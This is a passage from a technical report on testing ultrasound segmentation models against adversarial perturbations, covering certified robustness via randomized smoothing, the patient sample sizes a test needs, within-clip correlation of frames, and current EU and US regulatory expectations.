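Laousy and colleagues tested X-rays, skin photographs and colonoscopy images, but no ultrasound. With their best network and a radius of 0.67, the certified Dice was 0.90 for lungs but only 0.28 for collarbones, while an ordinary model without noise scored 0.97 and 0.93. The low collarbone score suggests that small nodules may also be hard to certify. The certified score also ignores pixels where the model abstains. If a nodule fills 5% of an image, abstaining on 5% of the pixels could remove the entire nodule from the score.

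The certified changes are tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the speckle attack's perturbation had an L2 norm of 5.9, about nine times the largest certified radius. Even SimBA's perturbation, with a norm of 0.29, exceeds the smallest radius. For a gain adjustment that brightens every pixel of a 256 × 256 image equally, a radius of 0.67 covers a shift of only 0.67 grey levels, or 0.16 dB on a 60 dB display.

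The guarantee covers multiplicative and correlated changes whose L2 norm is below R, but realistic changes of this kind are usually far larger. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 exposes the model to Gaussian noise of about 64 grey levels, while the resulting radius covers a typical change of only 0.17 levels per pixel. The model may be robust to speckle between those two sizes, but the certificate does not prove it.

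#### Certificates for other changes

A tester could instead apply the random variation to a scanner setting such as gain. Gain changes add up in decibels, so the same formula works for this single number. If the software varies the gain with a standard deviation of 3 dB and a label gets at least 75% of the votes, gain shifts of up to 2 dB will not change that label. On a 60 dB display, a 2 dB shift changes every pixel by 8.6 grey levels and has an L2 norm of 8.6. The certificate allows a much larger change because it covers only changes in gain. This calculation is an inference, and it holds exactly only if no pixels are clipped to black or white.

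*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) presents a related certificate for classifiers, not segmentation models. It covers gamma correction, which raises the brightness of every pixel to the same power. The method draws this exponent at random, and a Rayleigh distribution worked better than other choices for some settings. This use of the distribution is unrelated to Rayleigh speckle, because one random exponent applies to the whole image.

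Robustness to speckle is harder to certify because each grain varies separately, so there are again thousands of unknowns. There appears to be no published certificate for an ultrasound segmentation model under speckle-like noise. *CalCErt* (2026) reports that researchers have only begun to explore certified robustness in medical imaging, and its own certificates concern classifiers' confidence.

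### How many patients does the test need?

The thyroid study compared each image's Dice with and without a defence. For this type of paired comparison, the number of patients required is roughly

n = [(z₁ + z₂) / d]²

The effect size d is the average gain in Dice divided by the standard deviation of the gains. The study tested six combinations of attack and defence, so its one-sided significance threshold was 0.05/6, or 0.0083, which gives z₁ = 2.39. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 0.84.

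| Effect size d | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (stochastic ensemble against the Fourier-phase attack) | about 1,050 |
| 0.14 (denoising against the Fourier-phase attack) | about 530 |
| 0.30 | about 115 |
| 0.58 | 31 |

With 31 images, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.58 or more. The effects against the speckle attack, 0.61 to 0.73, were just large enough. If the gains follow a bell curve, the rank-based test that Dietrich and McShannon used needs about 5% more patients than the table shows.

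A tester should plan for the smallest gain that would matter rather than for the estimated effect of 0.14, which is very uncertain because it comes from 31 images. If the smallest gain that matters is recovering 30% of the Dice lost to the Fourier-phase attack, the effect size is about 0.30, based on the earlier estimate of how much gains vary between images, and the test needs about 115 patients. The full Stanford dataset has 167 patients, which would leave only 52 for training, so the tester would need more data or cross-validation, in which several models are each trained on a different subset of patients and tested on the rest.

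A test needs more patients to show that a failure is rare. To claim with 95% confidence that an attack changes the biopsy advice for fewer than 1% of patients, a manufacturer needs to test the model on at least 299 patients, even if the attack changes the advice for none of them.

#### Why frames are not patients

The 31 test clips contain 2,788 frames, but counting each frame separately would exaggerate the evidence. Neighbouring frames show the same nodule, scanned by the same person with the same machine, so a model that misses a vague edge in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

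The correlation ρ between results from the same clip determines how much information the frames add. With N frames in total and m frames per clip, the effective number of independent cases is approximately

N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

The thyroid clips have about 90 frames each. If ρ is 0.9, the 2,788 frames provide as much information as about 34 independent cases. The equivalent is 61 cases if ρ is 0.5 and about 280 if ρ is 0.1, which is still far fewer than 530. Adding more frames per clip can never raise the equivalent number of independent cases above 31/ρ.

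The extra frames are still useful because averaging the results within each patient makes that patient's score more reliable. A tester can then compare patients using these averages. Multiple nodules from the same patient should be handled similarly, since some patients in the Stanford dataset contribute more than one.

The final report should give each patient's lowest Dice score alongside the averages, as well as the size errors, vanished masks and changes in biopsy advice discussed in the previous section.

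### What do regulators ask for?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring adversarial testing. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or pass mark. Kumar and Blaivas report that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated medical devices.

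The tester should repeat the attacks after each update to a model, including any adaptive attacks on its defences, because an old robustness result may not apply to the updated model. In the United States, most AI-enabled ultrasound devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency's final guidance on change control plans, issued in December 2024 and updated in August 2025, allows manufacturers to make certain planned updates to a model without a new application.

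The agency also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft lists model evasion (adversarial attacks on inputs) as a cybersecurity threat but does not prescribe a particular attack to test. Kumar and Blaivas's August 2026 review does not include a final version in its list of regulatory milestones.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It can help a tester describe who might attack a model, but it is not a test protocol.

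None of these documents specifies an adversarial test for ultrasound segmentation, so a manufacturer could submit a PGD test with a budget of 8/255. An assessor who also wanted evidence about speckle, scanner settings or adaptive attacks would have to ask for it.
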